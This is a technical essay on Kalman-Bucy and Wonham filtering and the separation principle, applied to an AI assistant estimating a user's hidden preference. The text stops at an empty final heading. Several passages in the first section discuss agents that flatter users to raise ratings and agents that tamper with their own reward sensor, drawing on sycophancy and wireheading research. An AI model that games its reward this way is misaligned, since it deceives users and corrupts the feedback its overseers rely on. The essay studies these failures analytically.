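# Kalman-Bucy filtering of a hidden reward parameter, and whether the separation principle can guide an agent unsure of its own objective

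## Acting on a reward parameter that is never observed

In control theory, a filter is a rule for estimating something that no instrument measures directly, such as the true course of a rocket, from a stream of noisy readings. Engineers usually pair it with a controller, which uses the estimate to steer the rocket. The Kalman-Bucy filter, the best-known filter in continuous time, is exact when the system is linear and both the noise and the starting uncertainty are Gaussian (bell-shaped). The separation principle is a family of results under which engineers can design the filter and the controller separately.

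An artificial agent can face a similar problem about its own goal. Suppose its designers want it to serve a person, and serving them well depends on a number, θ, that describes what the person wants. The agent never observes θ and has to act while receiving only noisy ratings, choices and corrections. Whether it can use the engineers' method, estimating θ with a filter and then acting on the estimate, depends mostly on how its actions affect the signal and the person while it is still learning.

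### A signal with a hidden drift

The simplest model of such a signal is

dY = θ dt + σ dW

Here Y is the running total of the signal, and dY is its change over a short time dt. The hidden parameter θ is the drift, the average rate at which Y changes. W is Brownian motion, the standard model of pure noise. Over a time t it changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance t, and its changes over separate periods are independent. The noise level σ sets how much of this noise enters the signal. Of these quantities, the agent observes only Y.

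Suppose an assistant drafts documents for one user, and θ is how much she values speed over accuracy. If θ is positive, she prefers a quick rough draft, and if it is negative, she would rather wait for a careful one. She rates each job, and the assistant keeps a running total, Y, of how much higher she rates the quick jobs than the careful ones. Any one rating is a noisy measure of θ, since she may be tired or the topic may be dull. But the average over time t, Y/t, equals θ plus an error with standard deviation σ/√t. With θ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the typical error after one unit of time is 2, so the assistant can't be confident of the sign of θ. After 100 units, the typical error is 0.2.

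The equation assumes that θ is constant, that the assistant knows σ, and that the right-hand side does not depend on the assistant's actions. The last assumption is the problematic one.

### Evidence about the goal, or the goal itself

The assistant might treat the ratings Y as its objective and try to make them as large as possible, or it might treat them as evidence about θ and try to do work that suits a user with that θ. In the second case, it maximises the expected total of a reward r(x, u, θ), where x is the state of the work in hand and u is the action, and Y affects its choices only through its beliefs about θ. The two kinds of agent behave much alike while better work is the only way to get better ratings. Once flattery also raises ratings, only the agent that maximises Y has a reason to flatter, provided the other agent knows that flattery moved the ratings.

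Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, normally treats that reward as the objective. In chapter 1 of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) make total reward over the long run the agent's "sole objective". In chapter 3 they state this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a signal the agent receives. They place the computation of reward outside the agent because it "defines the task facing the agent", and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The designer therefore has to choose the right reward. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. The agent may be very unsure which actions bring reward,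 but it has no reason to doubt that reward is its objective.

Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, points out that a designer can write down exactly what a chess player wants, but that in most complex settings the specified reward is a stand-in for what people care about. The notes describe an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People chose between short clips of play, and researchers fitted a reward function to their choices. The program trained on that reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy explains this by saying that people favour clips that show progress towards a goal, so the fitted reward values progress as if it were the goal. The proposed remedy is for the agent to ask when it is unsure what someone wants. In the story of King Midas, the genie could have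 asked "are you really sure? even food?" when it noticed that it was unsure what the king wanted.

A model can include uncertainty about the reward without the agent using it to make decisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward function as a random variable because the agent does not know it, but has the agent optimise a proxy, which a designer might infer from people's choices. An agent that treated its signal as evidence about the true reward would account for that uncertainty in its decisions.

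### The belief state, and two meanings of "separation"

The agent stores what it has learned in its belief state, the probability distribution over θ given everything it has observed and done so far. If the agent starts from a Gaussian belief and the signal follows the equation above, the belief stays Gaussian, so its mean m and variance P describe it completely. The Kalman-Bucy filter updates both as ratings arrive. If θ can take only a few values, say "prefers speed" and "prefers accuracy", the belief is a short list of probabilities, which the Wonham filter updates.

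As long as the agent has the right model of its signal, it can expect its belief to sharpen, but it cannot expect the mean to move in any particular direction. If it could, it should have moved the mean already. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example that deciding to look in the fridge is not evidence that there is milk in it, though seeing the milk is.

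The literature uses "separation" for two different claims about belief states. The weaker claim is that the agent loses nothing by splitting its work between an estimator, which turns the history into a belief, and a controller, which turns the belief into an action. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl 2025, written in 2002) explains that this holds very generally, even when the controls change the quality of later measurements, as long as a single controller remembers all it has observed. But planning over beliefs can be as hard computationally as the original problem.

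The stronger claim, certainty equivalence, is that the agent may act as though m were the true θ and ignore P. This holds in the classical linear case. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) explains that the controller there needs only the Kalman estimate of the state.

Whether an agent can act on its estimate m of θ and ignore the variance P depends on the loss. Suppose the assistant chooses a setting u between speed and thoroughness, and the loss is (u − θ)². The expected loss is (u − m)² + P, so the best setting is u = m however large P is, and certainty equivalence holds. Now suppose the assistant can skip a final check, which gains 1 if θ is positive and loses 10 if θ is negative, and that m = 1. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance that θ is negative is about 3 in 100,000, and skipping has an expected value of almost 1. With a standard deviation of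 1, the chance is about 16 per cent, and the expected value is about −0.75. An agent that treats m as the true value of θ skips the check in both cases, while an agent that plans on the whole belief skips it only in the first.

Authors can seem to contradict each other about the separation principle because they use the term differently. Cohen, Knochenhauer and Merkel (2023), in *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty*, study a process whose drift contains an unknown constant and write that the principle "generally does not hold" there. They then solve the problem by computing the belief and planning on it. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) likewise holds that an observation process that depends on the control "destroys separation", and it also plans on beliefs. Cox, Källblad and Wang (2025), in *A Measure-Valued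 HJB Perspective on Bayesian Optimal Adaptive Control*, say the separation principle often refers to recasting a problem in terms of the belief, though they concede some ambiguity in the usage. The difference is in terminology rather than mathematics. In these problems the agent can plan on its belief, but it cannot in general choose actions without considering what it will learn from them.

### Four ways an action can matter

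Some actions change only the part of the world that the agent can already observe. If the assistant decides which document to draft first, the queue of work changes but the signal equation does not, so the ratings stay exactly as informative as before and P shrinks on a schedule that no action can alter. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) gives a one-step example in which one action leaves the system where it is and the other pushes it two units away. With a fixed level of sensor noise, the agent learns the same amount from either. For actions like these the separation principle holds. The agent can plan on its belief, and with linear dynamics and quadratic costs it can act on m alone.

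An action can also change how informative the signal is, so that σ becomes σ(u):

dY = θ dt + σ(u) dW

If the noise in Corva's example instead depends on the system's position, with variance 1 + x² at position x, the choice of action affects how much is learned. Staying put yields about 0.55 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and moving two units away yields about 0.17. Control theorists call an action's influence on the accuracy of later estimates the dual effect. Kreidl illustrates it with a physician who orders a blood test, which doesn't cure the patient but improves the choice of treatment. The drafting assistant can do the equivalent by sending a quick version and a careful version side by side. That takes extra work, but an assistant that only sends careful drafts will not find out how its user would have rated a quick one.

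Corva also recounts a classical result on when an agent can ignore how its actions affect what it learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if and only if the control has no effect on the error variance. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. In these problems, an agent whose actions don't affect the error variance can therefore safely act on the mean of its belief, and an agent whose actions do affect it sometimes can. One application that Cohen and colleagues have in mind is a trader who does not know how far their own orders move the price, and who learns nothing about it while not trading. In their numerical example, a stylised robot, the controller that accounts for future learning behaves significantly differently from the one that acts on the current mean.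 When actions affect what the agent can learn, it should still plan using its belief, but the mean alone is often not enough.

Worse, an action can bias the signal:

dY = (θ + b(u)) dt + σ dW

Suppose the user values accuracy, with θ = −0.5, and the assistant happens to add compliments to its quick drafts that raise their ratings by b = 0.8. The average rating difference then settles at 0.3, which looks like a preference for speed. Further ratings shrink P around this wrong value, so the assistant grows more certain of its mistake. It can subtract b if it knows b, but otherwise no number of ratings gathered under the same behaviour will separate θ from b.

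Such biases occur in practice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of four versions of the same chatbot. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was the best at keeping to correct answers when a simulated user pushed back. It scored 81.9 per cent on a test of truthfulness, against 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. People nevertheless rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the uninstructed one, so the bias isn't simply proportional to flattery.

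*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models in production, reports a similar problem with thumbs-up buttons. The signal was useful, since a model that predicted thumbs-up agreed well with the main measure of quality. But users tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press it when they were saying thank you at the end of a conversation. The signal was used as an extra score for ranking candidate replies, not trained on directly. The users' response to clarifying questions is a problem for an agent like Van Roy's genie, which would learn more about θ by asking, because the ratings count against asking.

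The person can distort the signal even if the agent does not. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who learns by trial and error but misperceives some outcomes in a fixed way. Someone who mistakes a fifth of their failures for successes will treat an option that works half the time as one that works 60 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of a user who perceives outcomes correctly and has an option that really does work 60 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart.

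An agent that treats its reward as evidence can still have an incentive to tamper with it. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that infers the true utility of each outcome from the reward it observes, and that could tamper with its own reward sensor. Because the agent takes every reward at face value, it treats a sensor stuck at the maximum as proof that things are going perfectly. It assigns each action the same value as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, and has the same incentive to tamper. A learning process whose expected result depends on the agent's own policy is called riggable in the reward-learning literature. So where actions can bias the signal, a filter is a safe guide only if the agent's model of the signal includes the bias.

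Finally, an action can change θ itself. A user who receives nothing but quick drafts for a year may stop caring about careful ones. Cox and colleagues review a long line of work in which the control acts on the hidden quantity, which only adds some terms to the filter. The evidence that chatbots change people's preferences is mixed. Naveed and Fain found that how often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between their four versions, though they cite other work in which sycophantic political conversations left people more extreme and more certain. Opinions about plastic bans are also only loosely related to what someone wants from an assistant. The harder problem is deciding whether the agent should serve the preferences the user had at the start or the ones the agent has given her. A filter can track θ as it changes, but it cannot settle that question.

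## How the Kalman-Bucy and Wonham filters estimate a hidden drift

Suppose for now that the drafting assistant's actions don't affect its ratings, so that dY = θ dt + σ dW holds exactly and the assistant only has to estimate θ. Both filters do this by applying Bayes' rule continuously as the signal comes in. When θ is constant and the prior is Gaussian, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra.

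### A constant parameter

Before any ratings arrive, the assistant's belief about θ is Gaussian with mean m₀ and variance P₀. Over a short time Δt the running total Y changes by ΔY. For a given θ, that change is Gaussian with mean θΔt and variance σ²Δt, so its probability density is proportional to

exp(−(ΔY − θΔt)² / (2σ²Δt))

The noise in separate intervals is independent, which lets the assistant multiply these densities together. After expanding the squares and dropping every factor that does not contain θ, the product over the whole period from 0 to t is

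exp(θY/σ² − θ²t/(2σ²))

This expression depends on the ratings only through their total, Y, so ten ratings in favour of quick drafts followed by ten against give the same evidence about a constant θ as the same twenty ratings in any other order.

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, which is proportional to exp(−(θ − m₀)²/(2P₀)). The exponent is still quadratic in θ, so the new belief is Gaussian too, and matching the coefficients of θ² and θ gives its variance and mean:

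1/P = 1/P₀ + t/σ²

m = P(m₀/P₀ + Y/σ²)

Statisticians call 1/P the precision of the belief. The prior contributes a precision of 1/P₀, and each unit of time adds 1/σ². The mean m is the average of the prior mean m₀ and the observed average Y/t, weighted by their precisions, 1/P₀ and t/σ².

With P₀ = 1, σ = 2 and t = 4, the precision is 1 + 4/4 = 2, so the variance has halved to 0.5. The prior and the data now have equal weight, so if the assistant began with m₀ = 0 and the ratings have averaged 0.6, its estimate is 0.3. The next halving of the variance takes 8 more units of time, and the one after that takes 16.

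### The innovation form

An agent that runs continuously needs a rule for changing its current belief when a little more signal arrives. Differentiating the two formulas gives one:

dm = (P/σ²)(dY − m dt)

dP/dt = −P²/σ²

In the first equation, m dt is the expected change in Y under the current estimate. The innovation, dY − m dt, is the amount by which the observed change differs from the expected one. The gain, P/σ², sets how far the estimate moves in response. It increases with the agent's uncertainty about θ and decreases with the noise in the signal.

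In the example, P = 0.5 and σ² = 4 give a gain of 0.125. Suppose Y rises by 0.5 over the next 0.1 units of time. At the current estimate of 0.3, the expected rise is 0.03, so the innovation is 0.47 and the estimate rises by about 0.06. An innovation of 0.47 is not unusual, since the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.63 over that interval.

If the model is right, the innovations contain no pattern that the agent could have predicted. *Filtering, Stability, and Robustness*, a doctoral thesis on filtering theory, proves this for a very wide class of hidden signals. Each innovation is the sum of new noise and the current error in the estimate, and both average zero given the past. The accumulated innovations, divided by σ, are a Brownian motion. A long run of innovations in one direction therefore suggests that something is wrong with the model.

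The two equations also imply that the variance the agent's belief loses equals the variance of the change in its mean, so the more the agent expects to learn, the more it expects to change its mind. Over the first four units of time in the example, the belief's variance falls by 0.5, and the mean m moves away from m₀ by a random amount whose variance is exactly 0.5.

Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, derived the filter differently, by looking for the linear function of past data with the smallest expected squared error. The error of that estimate must be uncorrelated with every past observation, since any remaining correlation could be used to improve it. When the noise and the prior are Gaussian, the best linear estimate is also the best estimate of any kind, and the result agrees with Bayes' rule. The standard approach at the time, which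 went back to Norbert Wiener, required solving an integral equation. Before they learned of each other's results, Kalman and Bucy had both found that it was better to turn this equation into a differential equation for the variance, which a computer can solve step by step.

The Kalman-Bucy filter can estimate a list of n hidden numbers that evolve linearly, using a signal made up of several noisy mixtures of them. It runs a model of the hidden numbers, compares the signal it predicts with the signal that arrives, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference. For a user with five trade-off weights, the belief consists of five means, five variances and ten covariances.

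If θ is constant, the gain equals 1/(t + σ²/P₀), which shrinks towards zero. Kalman and Bucy found the same result for a particle with a fixed but unknown velocity, and noted that the filter in that case lacks the stability they could guarantee in others. Suppose the user has θ = 0.5 for 100 units of time and then switches permanently to −0.5. With the numbers above, the estimate takes about another 100 units to return to zero, and by then the belief has a standard deviation of only 0.14. An agent that expects preferences to change needs to include that change in its model.

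### A parameter that wanders

A simple model of gradual change is

dθ = −κ(θ − θ̄) dt + η dB

Here B is a second Brownian motion, independent of the noise in the ratings. It pushes θ about at random, with a strength set by η, while the first term pulls θ back towards a long-run average θ̄ at rate κ. The user's taste for speed might rise in a busy month and sink back afterwards. For this model the Kalman-Bucy filter becomes

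dm = −κ(m − θ̄) dt + (P/σ²)(dY − m dt)

dP/dt = −2κP + η² − P²/σ²

Between ratings, the estimate now moves back towards θ̄, as the agent expects θ itself to do, and the innovations correct it as before. In the variance equation, −2κP appears because the pull towards θ̄ brings all possible values of θ closer together. The term η² is the uncertainty that the random pushes add, and −P²/σ² is what the ratings remove. This is a Riccati equation, a type of equation with a squared term in the unknown, here P.

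Setting dP/dt to zero and solving the quadratic gives the level at which the variance settles:

P = σ²(−κ + √(κ² + η²/σ²))

With σ = 2, κ = 1/16 and η² = 1/8, the agent's variance would settle at η²/(2κ) = 1 if it received no ratings. With ratings, the formula gives 4 × (−0.0625 + 0.1875) = 0.5. The variance here starts at 1 and never falls below 0.5, however many ratings the user gives, whereas for a constant θ it reached 0.5 after four units of time and kept falling.

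The variance P cannot stay at zero because uncertainty enters at the constant rate η², while the ratings remove it at the rate P²/σ², which falls to zero as P does. A thousand old ratings are excellent evidence about what the user wanted last year, but only the recent ones give much information about what she wants now. In the example, a rating's weight in the estimate halves about every 3.7 units of time.

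If θ wanders ten times more slowly over the same range, with κ = 1/160 and η² = 1/80, the floor drops only from 0.5 to 0.2. Adding a second signal also lowers the floor. Kalman and Bucy worked out the case of two signals with separate noise, in which the signals' precisions add. If the user's corrections to drafts were a second signal as noisy as her ratings, the original floor of 0.5 would fall to about 0.39.

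The filter also works when κ = 0, where θ is a pure random walk with no long-run average. Without data the agent's variance would grow indefinitely, but observations make it settle at ση, which is 0.2 if σ = 2 and η = 0.1. Kalman and Bucy stressed that their conditions for the variance to settle were much weaker than the usual requirement that the hidden quantity have a finite variance. They also showed that, as long as the hidden quantity keeps receiving fresh noise, the variance converges to the same level from any starting point, so two agents with very different initial confidence about θ end up equally unsure of it.

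### A choice between two goals

Sometimes an agent is unsure which of several distinct goals a user has. For example, the user may be writing for a quick internal discussion or for publication, and may switch between the two without saying so. Let θ be a in the first case and b in the second, with a > b, and let p be the agent's probability that θ = a. The user switches from b to a at rate α and from a to b at rate β, so in a short time dt, a user in state b has probability α dt of moving to a.

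W. M. Wonham derived the exact filter for hidden quantities of this kind in *Some Applications of Stochastic Differential Equations to Optimal Nonlinear Filtering* (1965). Halder and Georgiou (2019), in *Proximal Recursion for the Wonham Filter*, restate his equation for any finite number of values. With two values it reduces to

dp = (α(1 − p) − βp) dt + ((a − b)/σ²) p(1 − p)(dY − m dt)

where m = pa + (1 − p)b is the mean of the belief. The first term accounts for unseen switches. With no signal at all, p would settle at α/(α + β), the share of time that the user spends in state a over the long run. The second term is again a gain times an innovation. The gain is greatest when p is one half and vanishes at 0 and 1, so an agent that is almost certain barely moves p when a single reading contradicts it. As long as β is above zero, though, p cannot stay at 1, because the possibility of an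 unseen switch keeps pulling it down. This plays the same part as η² in the Kalman-Bucy variance equation.

The filter is easy to run by hand in steps of one unit of time. Let a = 1, b = −1 and σ = 2, and say that at the start of each step a user in state a moves to b with probability 0.1, while a user in state b moves to a with probability 0.05. Every step has two parts:

1. Predict. The new p is 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p).
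2. Reweight. Multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(ΔY/2), which is how many times more likely the reading ΔY is under a than under b, and turn the odds back into a probability.

Starting from p = 0.5, the prediction step lowers p to 0.475, or odds of about 0.905. A reading of +2 multiplies the odds by 2.72, giving 2.46, and raises p to 0.711. The table continues with three more readings, and its last column shows the variance of the belief about θ, 4p(1 − p).

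| Step | Reading ΔY | p after predicting | p after reweighting | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | +2 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.82 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.654 | 0.757 | 0.74 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.694 | 0.336 | 0.89 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.335 | 0.454 | 0.99 |

After four readings, the agent is almost as unsure as when it began. The first two readings were evidence for a, the third was strong evidence for b, and the fourth was weak evidence for a.

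Halder and Georgiou prove that a recursion of this kind converges to Wonham's continuous filter as the steps get shorter. They also show that the reweighting step solves a small optimisation problem, keeping the new belief close to the predicted one while fitting it to the latest reading. In simulations with three hidden states and steps of 0.001, their recursion matched a standard numerical solution of Wonham's equation and ran about ten times faster.

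*To spike or not to spike* (Bernardin, Chhaibi and colleagues, 2022) shows that as the noise in the signal shrinks, the filter's belief follows the hidden state more closely but also develops spikes, which are very brief jumps towards the other state when nothing has switched. Over a short enough window, an unusual run of noise looks just like a change in the drift. The paper's example is a memory chip that corrects a stored bit whenever the bit seems to have flipped. If the chip acts as soon as the estimated probability of a flip passes one half, then in the limit of very small noise, a false alarm is as likely as a real flip over any given period.

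The spikes barely affect average error because they take up almost no time. The remedy is to estimate where the state was a short time δ ago, using the data that have arrived since. When the two drifts differ by 1, Bernardin and colleagues write the delay as δ = Cσ² log(1/σ²). They prove that the spikes survive if C is below 2 and vanish if C is above 8, and they are confident that the true threshold is 2. With σ = 0.01 and C = 2, the delay is about 0.002 units of time. A person's ratings are far noisier than the current in a memory chip, so this low-noise limit does not describe them directly. Still, an agent that overhauls its behaviour as soon as p crosses one half risks reacting to a similar spike.

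### Why one variance follows a schedule and the other does not

The variance in the Kalman-Bucy filter does not depend on the ratings, so a designer can calculate its whole course before the first rating arrives. With P₀ = 1, σ = 2 and a constant θ, the variance after one, two, three and four units of time is 0.8, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5. The standard deviation falls to 0.25 after 60 units.

The Wonham variance depends on the agent's readings. Before the third reading in the table, the variance was 0.85. The reading of −3 raised it to 0.89, but a reading of +3 would have cut it to 0.33.

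The difference comes from the shape of the belief. Cox and colleagues write down the filter for a constant hidden quantity without assuming a Gaussian prior, and their equation implies that the mean always follows dm = (P/σ²)(dY − m dt). This holds for the two-valued belief as well, so both filters use the same gain for the mean. The variance obeys

dP = −(P²/σ²) dt + (S/σ²)(dY − m dt)

where S is the third central moment of the belief, the average of (θ − m)³, which measures how lopsided it is. A Gaussian belief is symmetric, so S is zero and stays zero, and what remains is the Kalman-Bucy schedule. A belief split between two values is lopsided except when p is exactly one half. If the agent leans towards a, then S is negative, so a reading higher than expected makes it surer and a lower one makes it less sure. The first term is the same in both cases and always negative. So as long as the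 goal is not switching, a Wonham filter also expects its variance to fall, though any single reading can raise it.

A prior that is neither Gaussian nor a short list of values is harder to handle. The variance then depends on S, whose own equation involves a higher moment, and the chain of equations need not end. Bensoussan and Yam (2019), in *Mean Field Approach to Stochastic Control with Partial Information*, treat linear systems that start from an arbitrary distribution and describe the resulting filter as "much more complex than in the gaussian case".

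The fixed schedule is convenient, but it means that no evidence can increase a Kalman-Bucy filter's uncertainty. Suppose the ratings average +2 for 30 units of time and −2 for the next 30. A filter that assumes a constant θ and starts with m₀ = 0 ends with m = 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, exactly as it would if the ratings had hovered around zero throughout. A person looking at the record would conclude that the user had changed her mind. The innovations reflect this change, running well below zero for the whole second half, but P does not depend on them.

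### A trade-off weight or a list of goals

The Kalman-Bucy filter is the natural choice for a reward parameter that is a matter of degree, such as how much accuracy a user will give up for speed. The belief can settle on any value, and the version with a wandering parameter allows for gradual change. A Gaussian belief gives some probability to weights outside the sensible range. This matters little once the standard deviation is small compared with that range, but it can matter early on.

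The Wonham filter suits a choice among a few distinct goals, such as whether a document should inform, persuade or entertain. With d possible goals, the belief consists of d − 1 probabilities, and the filter is exact. But the mean of such a belief can be misleading. If a = 1 and b = −1 are equally likely, then m = 0, which would describe a user indifferent between speed and accuracy. The agent knows she is not indifferent, and a compromise draft may suit neither kind of user. The list of goals also has to be right from the start. Reweighting multiplies each probability by a factor, so a goal that starts with zero probability stays there unless the model lets the user switch to it.

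Real users may need both kinds of parameter at once if they move between a few sorts of task and have a different trade-off weight for each. Engineers call such systems jump-linear. The exact filter usually has to track a full probability curve for each task, which is too much to compute in real time. *Filtering, Stability, and Robustness* describes an approximation that needs less computation, for an optical system that jumps between two modes, each of which pulls a continuous quantity towards a different level. The approximate filter keeps only the probability of each mode and one estimated level for each. In simulations it stayed close to the exact filter, and the two were almost indistinguishable where the signal was strong. Its small errors tended to shrink instead of building up, although the thesis gives no guaranteed bound on their size.

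## The case for separating estimation from control

If nothing an agent does can change how much it learns about θ, it has no reason to experiment. Its uncertainty at any given moment will be the same whatever policy it follows, so it can run the best filter it has and choose the action that suits the estimate. This is a theorem under the right conditions, and it is the best argument for separating estimation from control when the reward parameter is hidden.

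Separation also makes the agent easier to build. The filter depends on how noisy the signal is and how θ moves, while the controller depends on the effects of actions and the penalties for taking them. A team could check the filter on a log of old ratings, and the controller in a simulation where they set θ. If the penalties changed, they would have to recompute only the controller.

### Completing the square

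The classical theorem covers problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, or LQG for short. Suppose the drafting assistant has a setting that runs from careful to quick, and the setting the user wants wanders at random. Let x be the amount by which the assistant's setting is quicker than she would like. Her comments, such as "too hasty" or "too slow", are a noisy measure of x. With a single hidden quantity, the general problem is

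dx = (fx + gu) dt + η dB

dY = x dt + σ dW

For the assistant, u is the speed at which it changes its setting, so f = 0 and g = 1, and η dB is the wandering of what the user wants. The assistant tries to keep the gap small without changing its habits too abruptly. Up to a deadline T, it minimises

J = E ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt

where the weights q and r set how much the gap and the changes matter. It may choose u by any rule, linear or not, that uses only the past of Y.

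*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist) gives the standard proof for any number of variables. With one variable, the proof has five steps.

1. Let k(t) solve dk/dt = −2fk + g²k²/r − q, with k(T) = 0. This is a Riccati equation like the one for P, except that it runs backwards from the deadline. Write L for gk/r.

2. Apply Itô's rule, the chain rule for processes driven by Brownian motion, to kx². The equation for k turns the result into a perfect square plus terms that are easy to handle:

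   d(kx²) = [−qx² − ru² + r(u + Lx)² + η²k] dt + 2ηkx dB

3. Add this up from 0 to T and take the average. The dB term averages to zero, and kx² vanishes at the deadline, which leaves

   J = k(0) E[x(0)²] + ∫ η²k dt + E ∫ r(u + Lx)² dt

If the agent could see x, its optimal control would be u = −Lx, because only the last integral depends on its actions and this choice makes that integral zero.

4. The agent can't see x, so split x into its estimate m and the error x − m. The agent computes both u and m from its data, and given those data the error averages zero. The cross term therefore disappears, and E[(u + Lx)²] = E[(u + Lm)²] + L²P. The cost becomes

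   J = k(0) E[x(0)²] + ∫ η²k dt + ∫ rL²P dt + E ∫ r(u + Lm)² dt

5. If P does not depend on the agent's actions, only the last integral does, and u = −Lm makes it zero.

So the agent uses the same gain L as an agent that can see x, and applies it to the Kalman estimate. The first three terms of J come from the starting gap, the wandering and x being hidden.

With q = 1, r = 4, σ = 2, η = 0.1 and the deadline far away, k is 2 and L is one half. The assistant changes its setting at a rate of half the estimated gap per unit of time. The variance P settles at 0.2, so not seeing the gap adds 0.2 per unit of time to the running cost, while the wandering adds 0.02. About nine tenths of the running cost therefore comes from not seeing the gap, and no choice of u can lower that part.

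### The circularity in the early proofs

The fifth step requires P to be the same under every rule. If some rule made P smaller, the agent might do better by accepting a penalty in the last integral to reduce the integral before it. This is the dual effect, which *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) studies in discrete time.

There is a tempting argument that P cannot depend on u. Let x₀ and Y₀ be the gap and the signal that would have occurred if the assistant had never adjusted anything. Because the system is linear, x is x₀ plus the effect of the adjustments. The assistant knows its own adjustments, so m contains the same effect, which cancels from the error:

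x − m = x₀ − E[x₀ | Y]

The actions no longer appear explicitly, but the average on the right may still depend on them, because it is conditional on Y, the signal the assistant received, which its actions helped to produce. Georgiou and Lindquist call it a common mistake in the early literature to assume at this point, without further investigation, that the error variance is independent of the control. A nonlinear rule makes Y non-Gaussian, so the Kalman filter may no longer give the right conditional mean. A nonlinear rule might also extract more information from the signal than a linear one.

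The missing condition is that Y and Y₀ carry the same information at every moment, meaning that the history of either determines the history of the other. Then E[x₀ | Y] equals E[x₀ | Y₀], which no action can affect, and P is the same under every rule.

The assistant can easily recover Y₀ from Y by replaying its own rule on the signal to work out what it did, then removing the effect. If it made its setting 0.3 more careful at some point, the drift of the comments has been 0.3 lower since then, so it adds 0.3 back to the drift.

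Getting Y from Y₀ means running the feedback loop, in which the signal determines the action and the action changes the signal. With even a short delay between observing and acting, the loop can run one step at a time. The assistant can't respond to anything during the first step, so Y equals Y₀ there. The signal in that step determines the assistant's actions in the second step, which determine the signal there, and so on, so the usual discrete-time version of the theorem avoids the problem. Georgiou and Lindquist add that several textbooks derive the continuous-time result by shrinking the discrete time steps to zero. They call this circular unless someone first shows that the continuous-time variance obeys the limiting equation.

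Without a delay, a feedback loop made of ordinary parts can have a solution that depends on future input, or more than one solution. Georgiou and Lindquist give the example of a loop that feeds back its own output plus a delayed copy of that output. Its only solution is a perfect predictor, whose output now is the negative of its later input. In another of their examples, the control pushes the state x with a strength based on |x|^(2/3). With no noise and x starting at zero, the equations allow x either to stay at zero or to leave along the curve (t/3)³.

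They solve this by admitting only rules that are "deterministically well-posed", meaning that for every possible path of the noise, the loop has exactly one solution, which depends only on the past. They prove that Y and Y₀ carry the same information under any such rule, so u = −Lm beats every other rule in the class, linear or nonlinear. The class includes some discontinuous rules, which earlier proofs had excluded. But the condition can be hard to check, and it rules out some controls whose equations have a unique solution with probability one.

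A software agent acts in discrete steps, so feedback loops with several solutions don't arise. The agent must still know how its actions shift the signal, and those actions must not affect the signal in any other way. The first condition fails if the agent gives users compliments whose effect on ratings is unknown, and the second fails if its actions change the noise level σ.

### What Wonham proved in 1968

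In 1968, W. M. Wonham proved a separation theorem for rules of the form u = ψ(t, m), which set the action u from the time t and the estimate m. The function ψ must be Lipschitz in m, so the action can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the estimate. This excludes a rule that switches abruptly when m crosses a threshold.

Wonham's theorem is more general than the proof above in one respect, because the cost need not be quadratic. The optimal control may then depend on how uncertain the estimate is, so certainty equivalence can fail. Separation still holds, because P follows a schedule fixed in advance and the control therefore depends only on the current estimate and the time.

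Wonham also assumed that there are as many signals as hidden quantities and that the signals never come close to being redundant. Georgiou and Lindquist consider this a serious restriction and describe his proof as "far from simple". The assumption would hold for one trade-off weight and one stream of ratings but not for five weights and one stream, although the Kalman-Bucy filter itself can handle that case. Fleming and Rishel later found a much simpler proof for quadratic costs.

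Lindquist (1973), in *On Feedback Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, used a different method that avoids most of the technical restrictions when the cost is quadratic. He first solved an easier problem, in which the actions may depend on Y₀, a signal that no action can alter. Every feedback rule he admits produces actions that are also allowed in the easier problem, so none can achieve a lower cost than that problem's optimum. He then looked for a feedback rule that achieves this optimum. When the noise is Brownian and the agent sees only part of the state, this rule is linear in the data.

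Lindquist warned that a controller that implements the easier problem's solution directly, by reconstructing Y₀ and acting on it, would not be a proper closed-loop system and would lose some of the benefits of feedback, even though it might seem simpler to build.

Another approach defines the problem so that the circularity never arises. Bensoussan and Yam call the circularity a "chicken and egg effect", because the control depends on the observation, which depends on the state, which depends on the control. The usual solution is to start with a signal that is pure noise and choose the actions as a function of it. Reweighting the probabilities of the possible paths, using Girsanov's theorem, then gives the signal the drift those actions imply. Georgiou and Lindquist find this questionable for applications, where a controller has to respond to the data it actually receives.

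These disputes were about which rules to admit and how to prove the theorem. None overturned the LQG result, but they did lead to some overstatement. Georgiou and Lindquist note that Kwakernaak and Sivan, in their popular textbook, prove separation only for linear rules but claim that it holds "without qualification" in general.

### Aiming at a hidden target

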